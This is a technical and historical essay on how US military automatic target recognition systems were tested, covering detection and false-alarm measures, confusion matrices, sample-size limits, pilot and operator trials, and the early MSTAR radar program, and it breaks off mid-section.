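# How the military tested automatic target recognition, and what that suggests for assuring military AI

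## What automatic target recognition is and how its performance is measured

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the use of software to find military objects in sensor data and identify their type. In ATR, a target is any object of military interest, usually a vehicle such as a tank or missile launcher, but also a ship, sea mine or buried explosive. Militaries want this software mainly because sensors gather more imagery than people can look through. Dougherty (2005), in *Automatic Target Recognition*, a study for the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, found that the Air Force was using only a small fraction of what the sensors on its Global Hawk surveillance drone could collect, because image analysts could not have kept up with more.

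Systems vary a good deal in how much the software does alone. In aided recognition, the software marks candidate targets and a person decides what they are. At the other extreme, a missile picks out its own target after launch and no person looks at the image. In *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs*, Ratches, Walters and colleagues (1997) reviewed ten years of US Army work and judged that acceptable autonomous operation was still out of reach. Most of the research they described was on aided systems.

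The data usually come as images. Infrared cameras record heat, and a tank can be hotter or colder than the ground behind it, depending on the time of day and whether its engine has been running. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes gathered along a flight path into a detailed image, by day or night and through cloud. Television cameras and laser radar serve the same purpose at shorter range or in clearer air, and navies use sonar to look for mines. Whatever the sensor, most of the image is clutter, meaning everything that is not the target, such as grass, trees, buildings and civilian cars.

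### From a wide scene to a report

Because targets are so sparse, nearly all practical systems work in stages. Dan Dudgeon and Richard Lacoss described such a pipeline in their introduction to a 1993 issue of The Lincoln Laboratory Journal on automatic target recognition. A fast test runs over all the data and discards most of it, and slower, more specific tests run only on what remains.

In the same issue, *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, Owirka and Netishen, 1993) describes in detail a working example from Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The system's radar resolved objects one foot across from 7 km away.

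The prescreener, the system's first stage, finds bright spots in the image. For each cell, it subtracts the average brightness μ of 80 cells in a surrounding ring from the cell's own brightness X, then divides by the spread σ of those 80 cells. If the result, (X − μ)/σ, exceeds a fixed threshold, the cell counts as a possible target. A gap between the cell and the ring keeps the target's own echoes out of the comparison. The software then merges neighboring bright cells into clusters and cuts out a patch 120 feet on a side, called an image chip, around each cluster.

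For each chip, a discriminator slides and turns a target-sized rectangle to capture as much radar energy as possible. It then calculates three measures of texture, including the share of the energy that comes from the brightest 5% of points. Vehicles have a few very bright points, while a bush reflects energy more evenly. This step removes natural clutter, but most buildings and bridges pass it.

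Finally, a classifier compares the chip with stored reference images of a tank, an armored personnel carrier and a howitzer, using 72 views of each from all sides. The system labels the object as the target that matches best, provided the correlation score is at least 0.7. Otherwise, it labels the object clutter.

Novak and colleagues ran the system over 5 square km of clutter and 339 target images. False alarms fell from about 30 per square km after the prescreener to 3 after the discriminator and 0.3 after the classifier. All 177 targets without camouflage passed all three stages, but the team had trained the later stages on those same images and had set the thresholds so that none would be rejected. Of the 162 targets under radar camouflage, 82% remained after the prescreener, 75% after the discriminator and 70% after the classifier. More than half of the losses came at the prescreener,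 the first and crudest stage, and later stages cannot recover a target it has discarded.

### Detections, false alarms and the threshold

The probability of detection is the share of targets present that the system reports. Testers calculate it by dividing the number of correct detections by the number of targets in the reference data. They may count a report as correct if it falls within a set distance of the target's true position, or if its outline overlaps the target's by enough pixels. According to the textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures*, scoring rules can also excuse misses on the hard targets, those that are out of range, mostly hidden or under netting.

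False alarms are reports that match no target. Testers measure them as a rate, the number of false alarms per unit of area searched or per image. They don't use a probability because that would require counting the occasions on which a false alarm could have happened, and a landscape doesn't divide into such occasions. For cameras that look toward the horizon, where the area in view has no clear limit, testers count false alarms per square degree of view. The rate also depends on how testers count repeated alarms. *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives the example of one rock that sets off 30 false alarms a second in video, which a tester could count as 30 errors or as one.

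The probability of detection and the false alarm rate mean little separately, because a system that reported a target at every pixel would detect everything. Most recognizers score each candidate and report those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold finds more targets but also reports more clutter as targets. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, whose name comes from early radar engineering, plots the probability of detection against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes.

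Dougherty explains the curve with an exercise in telling boys from girls by height alone. A rule that calls everyone over 6 feet 3 inches a boy identifies 5% of the boys and mislabels no girls. Lowering the cutoff to 6 feet 1 inch identifies 20% of the boys but mislabels 1% of the girls. A cutoff low enough to identify 99% of the boys also mislabels 90% of the girls. The curve would look much better if the boys came from the basketball team and the girls from the gymnastics team, so readers of any ROC curve also need a description of who or what was in the test.

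The same study reported two points on the measured curve as of 2005 for radar images with 0.3-meter resolution. At a detection probability of 0.9, recognizers produced about one false alarm per square km. Lowering the detection probability to 0.5 reduced false alarms to 0.02 per square km, but the recognizers then missed half the targets instead of a tenth.

### Searching for rare targets

A false alarm rate that looks small can still produce many more false reports than correct ones. Suppose an aircraft surveys 10,000 square km containing 50 targets, with a detection probability of 0.9 and 0.1 false alarms per square km. The system correctly reports 45 targets but also produces 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 false reports, so about 4% of its 1,045 reports are correct.

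In general, with N targets in an area A, a detection probability P and a false alarm rate F per unit area, the share of reports that are correct is P × N / (P × N + F × A). The recognizer's designer can influence P and F, but N and A depend on how many targets the enemy has there and how large an area is searched. The same software can therefore look reliable on a test range with a target in every field and nearly useless over a province. Putting Dougherty's measured rates into the same imaginary search gives the following results.

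| Operating point | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection 0.9, 0.1 false alarms per square km (assumed) | 45 | 1,000 | 4% |
| Detection 0.9, 1 false alarm per square km (measured, 2005) | 45 | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| Detection 0.5, 0.02 false alarms per square km (measured, 2005) | 25 | 200 | 11% |

For half the reports to be correct while the system still finds 90% of the targets, the false alarm rate would have to be 0.0045 per square km.

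One answer is to check every report with a second, closer look, and Dougherty's study calculated how much that slows the search. For a sensor that covers 4,000 square km an hour and must stop searching during each check, the effective coverage is 4,000 / (1 + 4,000 × F × T), where T is the time per check in hours. With F at 0.1 and one minute per check, coverage drops to about 520 square km an hour, and the survey takes nineteen hours instead of two and a half. The formula assumes that the second look is always correct.

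### Naming the target

Target recognition involves more than finding an object, and the terms for the later steps are not always used consistently. In Army usage, as Ratches and colleagues define it, detection means telling an object from its background, classification means telling whether a vehicle has tracks or wheels, recognition means telling a tank from a personnel carrier or a self-propelled gun, and identification means naming the exact model. Each step needs a sharper image than the one before. Under a rule that John Johnson worked out for human observers in the 1950s, the image must resolve one pair of lines across the object's smallest dimension for detection, four for recognition and eight for identification.

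Others define recognition and identification differently. Dudgeon (1998), in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, noted that radar researchers typically use "recognition" for determining a vehicle's model, such as a T-72 tank, and "identification" for determining which individual vehicle it is, down to the serial number. In a program to tell armed people from unarmed ones, a person counted as identified once the system had established that he was carrying a large weapon and not a length of lumber. Identification rates are therefore nearly useless for comparison unless they are reported with the definition used.

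Testers use a table called a confusion matrix to record how often a system mistakes one type of object for another. The one below, from the test by Novak and colleagues, covers camouflaged vehicles and pieces of clutter that had already passed the earlier stages. Each row is what the object really was, and each column is the system's answer.

| True type | Tank | Personnel carrier | Howitzer | Clutter |
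|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 89% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Personnel carrier | 0% | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| Howitzer | 0% | 13% | 71% | 16% |
| Clutter | 0% | 14% | 0% | 86% |

The four correct entries, on the diagonal, average 85.5%, but that average doesn't show which mistakes the system made. Whenever it wrongly called something a target, or gave a real target the wrong type, its answer was "personnel carrier". One clutter object in seven received that label. The system correctly labeled 96% of personnel carriers, its highest score for any type, but "personnel carrier" is also its least reliable label. If all four kinds of object were equally common, 72% of personnel carrier reports would be right (96 of every 134). With ten clutter objects for each vehicle of a given type, the figure falls to 37%. For anyone deciding whether to fire, the clutter row matters far more than the average, because clutter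 objects may have people inside who aren't involved in the fighting.

The matrix has a clutter column only because the designers let the classifier decline to choose a target label. Many tests use a forced choice instead, in which the system must give every object one of the target labels. If the test set contains only targets, the score shows no harm from this. Dudgeon recommended neither practice as a standard but described the common remedy, which is to add an answer such as "none of the above" or "unknown". The drawback is that some real targets also get that answer, as 16% of the howitzers did.

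Recognizers have difficulty with confusers, which are objects that are not targets but resemble one to the sensor. Dougherty's study reported results from a test with 12 target types and 15 vehicles that were not targets. At the high-detection setting, the recognizers named a target's type correctly 85% of the time, but they also labeled half of the non-targets as targets. For non-target vehicles of about the right size, that error rate was 90%. The study warned against using such algorithms autonomously near civilians or friendly forces. Its clutter figure of one false alarm per square km does not include these errors. If the 10,000 square km in the earlier example contained a thousand civilian trucks, a 90% error rate would add about 900 false reports. These figures are from 2005, but the same calculation applies to any system whose test set left out the kinds of vehicles found where it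 is used.

Many recognizers attach a probability to each report, and users will naturally read 0.9 as a nine in ten chance that the object is a target. That reading can be far off even when the recognizer gives every target a higher probability than any piece of clutter. To check the probabilities, Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross proposed in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)* that testers sort the results by reported probability into five groups of equal size, then compare the average reported probability in each group with the fraction that were targets.

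One cause is that developers often calculate these probabilities as if all classes were equally common, even when targets are rare. Suppose a chip gets a reported probability of 0.9 on the assumption that half of all chips contain a target. That is evidence of 9 to 1 in favor of a target. If only one chip in a hundred contains a target in the field, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 0.08. As late as 2003, *An informative confidence metric for ATR*, from Sandia National Laboratories, said that the field had generally overlooked the need for a clear measure of confidence in each report.

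### What a finite test can show

All of these figures are estimates from a limited number of trials, and a perfect result is the easiest to misread. If a system fails with probability p and trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving gives p as roughly 3/n. A test of n trials with no failures therefore shows only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That limit is 3% after 100 trials, 1% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000. The rule is common in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of an operation with a complication rate of zero, in their 1995 paper *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

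For false alarms, the area searched replaces the number of trials. If a search of A square km produces no false alarms, the true rate is below about 3/A per square km with 95% confidence. Novak and colleagues had 5 square km of clutter, so even a search with no false alarms could only have shown that the rate was below 0.6 per square km. Their result of about 0.3 corresponds to one or two false alarms, and two would be compatible, at the same confidence level, with a true rate as high as 1.3. The clutter row of their matrix also rests on few objects. At 3 per square km, the 5 square km contained about 15 objects, and 14% of 15 is about two. The 95% interval around two in fifteen runs from about 2% to 40%.

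Kerekes (2008) observed that studies of target detection commonly presented detection rates and ROC curves without error bars, even though these were based on modest numbers of targets and very few false alarms. For confusion matrices, Dudgeon advised printing the counts alongside the rates so that readers can see how much data each entry is based on.

Independence is the hardest condition for tests of target recognition to meet. Ten seconds of video of one parked truck, at 30 frames a second, yields 300 images, but these are in effect one trial. Consecutive frames of a still scene differ only by atmospheric and electronic noise, so a system that is right about the first frame will nearly always be right about the rest. If the system gets all 300 right, a tester who counts them as independent trials and applies 3/n would put the error rate under 1%, although one success is compatible with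 a failure rate of up to 95%.

Radar collections have a milder version of the problem. The public images from MSTAR, a US research program of the 1990s, include 232 pictures of a single T-72 tank at one depression angle (the angle below the horizontal at which the sensor looks down). The pictures show the tank from different sides, so they provide some evidence of how well a recognizer handles changes in a target's orientation. They provide very little evidence of how well it would recognize other T-72s, which have different dents and different equipment strapped on. For that question, the number of trials is closer to the number of vehicles than to the number of pictures.

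### Conditions, truth and the argument for use

A test result holds for the circumstances of the test. The field calls these operating conditions, meaning everything about the target, sensor and surroundings that alters the data a recognizer receives. Examples are an open hatch, the season, the depression angle and a line of trees beside the road. *Definitions and Performance Measures* mentions dead insects on the window of an infrared camera as a condition that test data tend to lack. There are far too many combinations to test them all, so testers choose some, and readers of the results need to know which.

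Scoring also requires ground truth, meaning independently established facts about what was present and where. On a test range, satellite positioning units on the vehicles can supply locations, but people must still decide which pixels belong to the tank and which to the bush in front of it. Ground truth is harder to establish outside a test range. By the rule above, verifying a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square km would require identifying every vehicle-like object across at least 3,000 square km, and across a larger area if any false alarms occurred. The textbook chapter puts the area closer to the size of Connecticut and calls the task infeasible.

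Developers who have seen the test images can tune a system to them, knowingly or not. Testers guard against this by using sequestered data, which are withheld from the developers. In a sonar trial, DRDC Atlantic, a Canadian defense research center, ran its mine recognizer on images for which an Australian laboratory had withheld the ground truth, and the recognizer found only 39% of the minelike objects. After receiving the ground truth, the Canadians found a badly chosen constraint in their software and greatly improved the result by removing it. The repair was useful, but the better score no longer came from a blind test. They would need new withheld images to measure how much of the gain carried over to data they had not seen.

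Military testing has two broad parts. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its specification, such as a stated detection probability at a stated false alarm rate. Operational testing checks whether typical users can do their mission with it in realistic conditions. A system may pass developmental testing and fail operational testing for reasons that don't appear in a ROC curve. Dougherty's study described a program that changed its sensor between development and production and then discovered that recognition had worsened because the stored target signatures came from the old sensor. It also found that the displays of current recognizers often replaced one kind of confusion with another, which was one reason analysts resisted them.

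Commanders and regulators need testing to provide assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Engineers in safety-critical industries set out the grounds for this confidence in an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to a claim of acceptable behavior. The claim has to be specific. For an aided recognizer, it might be that, over open farmland in summer, the system finds at least 85% of the listed vehicles and gives the analyst no more than one false alarm per 10 square km, and that the analyst rejects nearly all of the false alarms before anyone acts on them.

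That claim depends on several smaller ones. The test images must resemble what the sensor will deliver over that farmland, including its tractors and trucks. The ground truth must be right, and the developers must not have seen it. The test must include enough separate vehicles and cover enough area to support the numbers. Analysts must have shown that they catch the false reports when working at their normal pace on the real display. Each of these claims rests on different evidence, and more of one kind cannot make up for a lack of another. For example, ten thousand more images of the same tanks would not support the claim about tractors.

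## Infrared recognizers in Army laboratory tests and in the cockpit

Between the early 1980s and 1997, the US Army tested more than 75 implementations of target recognition, mostly on images from forward-looking infrared cameras, which detect heat and so work at night. Most testing took place at the Army's night vision laboratory at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, and almost every recognizer developed for the Defense Department went through its facility at least once. Much of the data went into the classified literature, and some developers restricted what the Army could publish about their designs. The 1997 review by Ratches and colleagues therefore describes general classes of algorithm and names no products.

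The Army needed so many experiments because nobody could predict a recognizer's performance from its design. The only way to measure that performance was to build the recognizer and run it on images covering the scenes it might be used in.

### Model tanks and withheld images

The Army's first image collections were temperature maps that staff made by hand, aiming a radiometer at one spot on a vehicle after another. Imaging radiometers later captured the whole vehicle at once. The most ambitious collections paired infrared with radar and showed vehicles from many angles in a range of places and climates. Infrared collections need this variety because a vehicle's heat pattern changes so much. Covering every combination in the field cost too much, so the Army turned to artificial scenes.

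For its controlled tests, the laboratory used a terrain board, a model landscape built at a scale of 1 to 400, so a 7-meter tank was less than 2 cm long. Staff painted the model vehicles, rocks and trees by hand in shades that represented heat. They filmed the board with a television camera and swapped black for white to make the picture look like infrared. This let the laboratory test algorithms built years apart on the same scene. Ratches and colleagues described the board as a way to compare algorithms, not to measure their absolute performance, although several experiments had found statistically identical results on the board and on real infrared images of the same arrangement.

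Computer-generated scenes were a less reliable substitute. James Ratches, the laboratory's retired chief scientist, reported in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (2011) that recognizers found about as many targets in simulated images as in real ones but had a very different false alarm rate. The suspected cause was that simulated backgrounds contained different target-like patches from real ones.

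Government laboratories held the test images. Developers trained their recognizers on one set of images, and government staff scored them on another. Rockwell International's *Multi-Sensor Feature Level Fusion* (1991), the final report on an Army contract, gives scores for two sets of images that the company had used in development but none for the test set, because the government did that scoring. University groups with foreign students could not obtain the classified images, and Ratches complained that the field had to accept algorithms developed on civilian vehicles on American highways. Cleared contractors regularly disputed whether the government's sample of conditions was fair.

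To draw a ROC curve, testers sorted all the reports by the recognizer's confidence and worked down the list, moving a point up the graph for each detection and to the right for each false alarm. Laboratories had different rules for what counted as a detection. Some accepted any report inside an error box around the target, while others accepted a report only if its center fell on the vehicle. Under the stricter rule, a mark just beside a tank counted as a false alarm, even though it would have drawn a person's eye to the right place.

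### Scores in the laboratory

Recognizers of the early 1980s found patches that stood out from their surroundings, traced an outline around each and measured features such as its perimeter or its ratio of height to length. A statistical classifier then assigned each patch a label based on those measurements. In government tests, these systems found at most 70% of targets even in low clutter, and their labels were little better than guesses. False alarms were unacceptable in all but the most benign scenes. Performance fell further when the test included vehicles or surroundings missing from the training data. Ratches and colleagues blamed the features, which designers had picked by intuition without analyzing how the images formed.

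From 1988, the Army tested recognizers that compared each patch of an image with stored templates of the targets. Detection rose to about 80% in low to medium clutter, and recognition improved more, but the false alarm rate remained high. The tests had also become harder, so a chart of scores by year understates the progress. In 1984 and 1986, testers had used backgrounds with no clutter because the early systems produced so many false alarms.

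Every recognizer detected fewer targets when contrast was weak. The laboratory ran eight algorithms on images with different signal-to-noise ratios, defined here as the difference in brightness between a target and its local background, divided by the sensor's noise. The detection curves for very different algorithms all bent at a ratio of about five, and nobody could explain why. Some recognizers kept finding targets below that ratio, but only because their thresholds were lower, and they also produced many false alarms.

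Distance and background also affected detection. In a test of one template-matching algorithm, detection fell as the image became coarser, as it does at longer range. High clutter lowered the best achievable detection rate by up to 40%. In high clutter, detection also fell when the image was very sharp, because the algorithm could no longer find the boundary between the target and a neighboring object.

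Clare Walters, who gathered most of the laboratory's data, also gave the same images to people and to recognizers. The images had fairly low clutter, and the people had to name every target they detected and could not answer "don't know". The table shows the average for each group, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Measure | Recognizers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Targets detected | 69% (60–87%) | 68% (52–83%) |
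| False alarms per square degree | 8.2 (3.5–13.3) | 0.23 (0.02–0.9) |
| Correct type, three choices | 71% (54–73%) | 66% (34–80%) |
| Correct type, eight choices | 29% (27–35%) | 59% (30–81%) |

The recognizers detected targets as well as people did, but in a view two degrees on each side, the average recognizer would have produced 33 false alarms and the average person about one. Even the best recognizer had nearly four times as many as the worst person. Recognizers also matched people at choosing among a tank, a personnel carrier and a truck, but did half as well with eight vehicles to choose from. They correctly identified an M60 tank only 17% of the time, compared with 77% for people, and more often mistook it for an M163 antiaircraft gun. People and machines also confused different pairs of vehicles, which suggested that they relied on different features.

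Adding a second sensor was the most promising way to reduce false alarms. In an airborne test over desert, combining infrared with laser or millimeter-wave radar data reduced false alarms almost tenfold at a given detection rate. A test over farmland and woods also showed a large drop. Ratches and colleagues noted that no theory had predicted this improvement and that researchers had found the idea through intuition and trial and error.

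### Measuring the difficulty of the images

Researchers knew early on that an 80% detection rate could be excellent or poor, depending on how hard the images were. Bhanu (1986), in *Automatic Target Recognition: State of the Art Survey*, wrote that the evaluation of recognition algorithms was still in its infancy. Developers had reported good classification on very limited sets of images, but in practice their systems had been only partly successful and had produced many false alarms. One comparison of methods for separating targets from background used 51 images. There were no standard definitions of detection or classification, and studies of classifiers generally included no statistical analysis.

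Bhanu asked whether a set of test images was representative, independent and large enough. He suggested 10 to 200 samples for every combination of vehicle type, viewing angle and scenario. Eight vehicle types seen from eight angles in ten scenarios make 640 combinations, which would require 6,400 to 128,000 images.

He also proposed measuring the images, so that testers could state how hard a set was and choose a representative sample. One measure counts edge points, where brightness changes sharply, because target-like objects tend to lie near them. If a tenth of the pixels in a 500-by-600-pixel image with 256 gray levels are edge points, the image's information content by this measure is 30,000 × log₂ 256, or 240,000 bits. Other measures add up how far each pixel differs from the average of its neighbors, or count objects that look like targets but are not.

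In a 1991 paper, Clark and Velten made another attempt to characterize images for evaluating recognizers, using ideas from information theory. The Army's reviewers, Ratches and colleagues, wrote that this line of work had not succeeded and that known image measures had little correlation with how recognizers performed. The laboratory still had trained observers rate each scene's clutter as low, medium or high by eye.

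The main obstacle is that difficulty depends on the target as well as the scene. In infrared images of the American desert, cacti look like people, but very little looks like a car. The same picture has high clutter for someone searching for soldiers and low clutter for someone searching for trucks, but an edge count gives it the same number for both tasks. Ratches and colleagues concluded that a measure had to take the target into account to work, and suggested sliding an image of the target across the scene to see how often something matched.

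Rockwell International did use measures tied to the target. One was √N × |A − B| / √(σ_A² + σ_B²), where A and B are the average brightness of the target and of the area around it, σ_A and σ_B are the spreads in brightness within each, and N is the number of pixels on the target. A large target that contrasts strongly with an even background scores high. Together, the measures indicated that the government's test images would be harder than the training images. One reason, which the engineers could see by eye, was that cleared road surfaces added bright clutter to the center and right of the test scene. The company did not report the test results, so readers cannot check the prediction from its report.

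The company's training results show how much a score can depend on the choice of images. When people drew boxes around 825 vehicles by hand, so that the software only had to name them, it was right 56% of the time. Across eight groups of images, that figure ranged from 36% to 77%. The worst group contained vehicles that partly hid one another, as well as light tanks and jeeps, which the software rarely named correctly in any group. The engineers had marked the best group as cluttered, which would suggest a low score, but it consisted mostly of M60 tanks and M113 personnel carriers, the types that the software recognized best.

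Accuracy also depends on how many vehicle types the software has to choose from. On the same images of 210 vehicles, it named 67% correctly when it had five types to choose from and 43% when it had ten.

### The Comanche images

In April 1992, the Army collected infrared images at Fort Hunter Liggett, California, for the Comanche, a scout helicopter that it later canceled. The set contains 1,225 images, each covering 1.75 by 1.75 degrees. Every image shows one or two targets against hilly, wooded ground, and the ground truth gives each target's type, position, distance and orientation. The collection was large compared with the 51-image comparison, but it came from one place in one month and contained no empty scenes.

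Der, Chan and colleagues (2002), in *Automatic Target Acquisition of the DEMO III Program*, described a detector that the Army Research Laboratory had trained only on these images. It was for a robot scout vehicle that would send pictures back to a soldier. The detector calculated seven features at every pixel. The most important was the brightest point within a rectangle 7 meters wide and 3 meters high, since a vehicle's engine or exhaust is often the hottest thing in cool woodland.

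The team then tested the detector on images from two other places. Images taken in Grayling, Michigan, in August 1992 were about as difficult as the training set. Those taken in Yuma, Arizona, in July were much harder, because many patches of desert looked hotter than the targets. Der and colleagues still concluded that the detector was not sensitive to the background it had trained on, and they attributed the difference to the scenes. That may be right, since the detector was very simple. But they had no version trained on desert images for comparison, and no accepted measure of difficulty that could have shown whether it was.

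The lack of empty scenes is a particular problem for this detector because it reported a fixed number of candidates per image and scored each feature by how far it stood out from the average of that image. In an empty scene, a warm rock could therefore score as high as a tank. A scout vehicle would spend most of its time looking at empty scenes, and a test on the Comanche images could not have shown how many false reports the vehicle would send.

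Later data from the same program had similar gaps. The team trained a recognizer to tell apart an M113, a Humvee and two kinds of heated plywood target board. The training set had 2,080 images of the Humvee but only 14 of one kind of board and 22 of the other. The recognizer was right on 60% of the 109 test images. None of those images showed a Humvee, so the result doesn't measure how well it recognized the vehicle with the most training images.

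### Recognizers with pilots and operators

All the scores so far are for software working alone, although most of these systems were meant to help a person. In 1993, the Air Force put a prototype recognizer into the LANTIRN targeting pod of an F-16 fighter. The pod's infrared camera had a magnified view only 1.67 degrees wide, which pilots compared to looking through a soda straw. The Air Force hoped a recognizer would find mobile targets, such as missile launchers, sooner than a pilot could.

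*Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task* (Turner, 1995) describes the trial, which Turner helped to run. The trial had 29 flights of four passes each, two with the recognizer and two without. The pilot received target coordinates of varying accuracy, found the targets and simulated as many missile launches as possible. On the aided passes, the recognizer picked out targets in order of confidence, and the pilot answered each one with "launch" or "disregard". The team recorded right and wrong designations, the number and distance of launches, and the pilot's workload.

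The results are classified, and Turner said the flights had produced only trends because there were too few trials and too little control over conditions. The trends suggested that pilots did much worse at long range, where the recognizer seemed to do best. The trial also could not show how well pilots would catch the recognizer's mistakes, because they had instructions to follow its recommendations explicitly. That question became urgent with Patriot missile crews in Iraq in 2003.

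The flights also produced hours of infrared video, which the Air Force used to test three more recognizers on the ground. Turner wanted to compare them with people but found that psychologists and recognizer testers measured performance differently. Psychologists used d′, a measure of how well someone separates targets from background, regardless of how cautious they are. To calculate it, they converted the detection rate and the false alarm rate to standard deviations on a normal curve, then subtracted the second from the first. A person who reports 75% of targets, and reports a target in 25% of empty scenes, has a d′ of about 1.35. The calculation requires a false alarm probability, which can't be determined from continuous video of terrain.

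Engineers instead counted false alarms per report. This let them plot recognizers of different speeds on one graph, but it hid large differences in how often they reported. One recognizer reported about 150 times per kilometer of approach, and another about five times. At one false alarm per report, the faster one would have marked about 150 false targets per kilometer, though many of those might have been repeated reports of the same object.

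For the follow-on study, Turner showed the video to 12 people and scored them by both methods. The two scores were closely correlated, so people and machines could now be compared on the engineers' scale, but Turner left that comparison for later work. People detected fewer targets as range increased, and the decline was steeper in humid air. Most of the evidence for the effect of humidity comes from comparing two sites, humid Eglin in Florida and dry Edwards in California. The sites also differed in clutter, so the study could not fully separate the effects of humidity and clutter.

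A simulation for the Army and NASA gave more evidence about how people use a recognizer's output. In *Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation*, De Maio and Becker (1994) asked 12 Apache helicopter aviators to search an area and send a list of the targets in it. The aviators either searched manually with an infrared camera or used one of two simulated recognizers, one with infrared alone and the other with infrared and radar. The experimenters set each recognizer to detect either 60% or 90% of targets. At the 90% setting, the combined system produced 4.5 false alarms per scan and the infrared-only system produced 19.8.

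The largest benefit was safety. An aviator searching by hand kept the helicopter in view of the enemy for 258 seconds on average. With a recognizer, he could rise, scan, drop back behind cover and study the results there, which cut the exposure to between 37 and 61 seconds. Accuracy hardly changed. Across all conditions, the aviators missed only 42 of 3,095 targets. The recognizers alone would have missed 10% or 40%, but the aviators found most of those targets themselves. The images were unusually clear and the vehicles were stationary, however, so a real crew could expect to miss more.

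The combined system shortened the total time needed to compile the list by about 20%, but the infrared system saved no time over searching by hand, because the aviators had to look at and reject so many false alarms. The display made this worse. It showed the first 18 detections as small pictures that an aviator could accept or reject with one touch. For the rest, he had to step through the camera frames one by one. With ten real targets, the infrared system at its 90% setting produced about 29 detections, so more than a third of them had to be checked the slow way. The 18-picture limit made the recognizer less useful without changing its ROC curve.

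The aviators also searched a smaller area with a recognizer. In sample trials, they looked at between 48 and just over 100 square degrees with it, and between 150 and more than 400 without it. The assigned area was 270 square degrees. More than half of the targets that they missed with a recognizer had never appeared on their screens, because the software had not detected them and the aviators had not looked in the right frame. The 90% setting reduced these misses but produced more false alarms and made the job slower. The recognizer's false labels did not lead the aviators to accept objects that looked nothing like a target.

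The Air Force's study of a radar recognizer was smaller and measured less. *A Human Factors Evaluation of ESAR/ATR Integration for the Theater Missile Defense* (Riegler, Stewart and colleagues, 1998) studied operators on JSTARS, a surveillance aircraft whose radar watches the ground. Software from Sandia National Laboratories drew colored boxes around suspected mobile missile launchers in the radar images and labeled each one, for example to show whether its missile was upright. The team interviewed two image analysts about their tasks, gave questionnaires to four operators after demonstration flights and sent an observer on one 11-hour flight. The team did not measure whether the operators found more launchers or made fewer mistakes.

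All four operators found the recognizer useful and said it improved their awareness of the situation. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no effect, their average ratings for awareness ranged from 4 to 4.75, depending on the type of information. The answers on workload were mixed. Only three operators gave them, and one said that every type of information had somewhat increased his work. Riegler and colleagues still concluded that the system improved awareness without increasing workload.

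The comments were more informative than the ratings. The recognizer ran in its own display, so operators couldn't see their normal display while using it, and one operator warned that it would become a single person's entire job. Another found that saving a cropped part of an image lost the target's latitude and longitude, which a strike aircraft needed. Operators also asked for a simple confidence figure beside each box, such as 80%, to help them decide what to target, though this would help only if the figure was accurate.

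### Ratches's judgment in 2011

After almost 40 years at the Army's laboratory, Ratches wrote in 2011 that the available performance was "largely deficient compared to the requirements". His main reason was false alarms, which could be so frequent in medium to high clutter that operators would turn the recognizer off. False alarms were also dangerous because a tank that fires at a false target gives away its position. His second reason was how much targets vary with angle, weather, use and camouflage. Fourteen years after the earlier review, there was still no reliable measure of clutter. He also blamed secrecy for keeping universities' new ideas out of the field.

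Part of the shortfall came from rising demands: recognizers could improve steadily and still fall further behind what the Army wanted. During the Cold War, it wanted software to tell tanks from trucks in a battle between armored forces. By 2011, it wanted to know whether a person on a city street had hostile intent.

Ratches did think some uses worked. Aided recognition was useful in low clutter, and in some tests a person with a recognizer had acquired targets about ten times faster than a person alone. Recognition worked better from the air than from the ground, because vehicles seen from above are harder to confuse with their surroundings and the aircraft's altitude helps estimate distance. Software that detected movement, or changes between two pictures of the same place, also had some success in the surveillance missions of the time. The robot scout program is another, modest example.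 Its detector reduced the amount of imagery the vehicle had to send by radio, and a soldier still made the final decision.

None of this is public evidence that a fielded recognizer worked well in combat. Ratches wrote that reliability was generally unacceptable in all but a few situations. He did not say which ones, and he acknowledged that the statement was hard to support without classified sources. He expected aided recognition to mature first and thought fully automatic recognition might never be achieved.

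## The MSTAR program and its tests under changed conditions, 1995 to 1999

The Army's infrared testers often learned how much a recognizer depended on its surroundings only when they ran it on images from another location. The Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition program (MSTAR) planned for such changes from the start. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, renamed DARPA in 1996, funded it, and the Air Force's Wright Laboratory in Ohio managed it. MSTAR aimed to recognize many types of vehicle in SAR images, even when their turrets were turned, their equipment differed or they were partly hidden.

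### Predicting a signature and matching it

Many radar recognizers of the 1990s, including Lincoln Laboratory's, relied on a library of stored reference images. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, by Novak, Owirka and colleagues, described a newer system from the laboratory that sharpened the radar image and then matched it in two stages. A recognizer of this kind can handle only the situations in its library. If the library has no radar image of a T-72 tank with its turret turned to the side, the recognizer has nothing to match that tank with.

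MSTAR's engineers wanted the computer to compute missing images as it needed them. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) wrote in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* that a key advantage of this method is that engineers can adjust a model of a vehicle to a new situation without retraining the recognizer.

*Feature and Extractor Evaluation Concepts for Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)* (Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues, 1995) lists the system's six modules. Focus of Attention is the prescreener, which cuts out chips. Indexing proposes a first list of possible types and orientations. Search then picks one hypothesis, for example a T-72 facing northeast with its turret forward. Predict uses a three-dimensional model to calculate the features that tank should show on radar, Extract measures those features in the real chip, and Match scores how well the two agree. Search uses the score to refine or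 drop the hypothesis, and the loop repeats until the system reports a target type or clutter.

Some features were local, such as the positions of the brightest points, and others described whole regions, such as the radar shadow or the vehicle's overall length, width and orientation. Because nobody can predict every pixel's brightness exactly, the Predict module sometimes supplied a range of likely values for each pixel.

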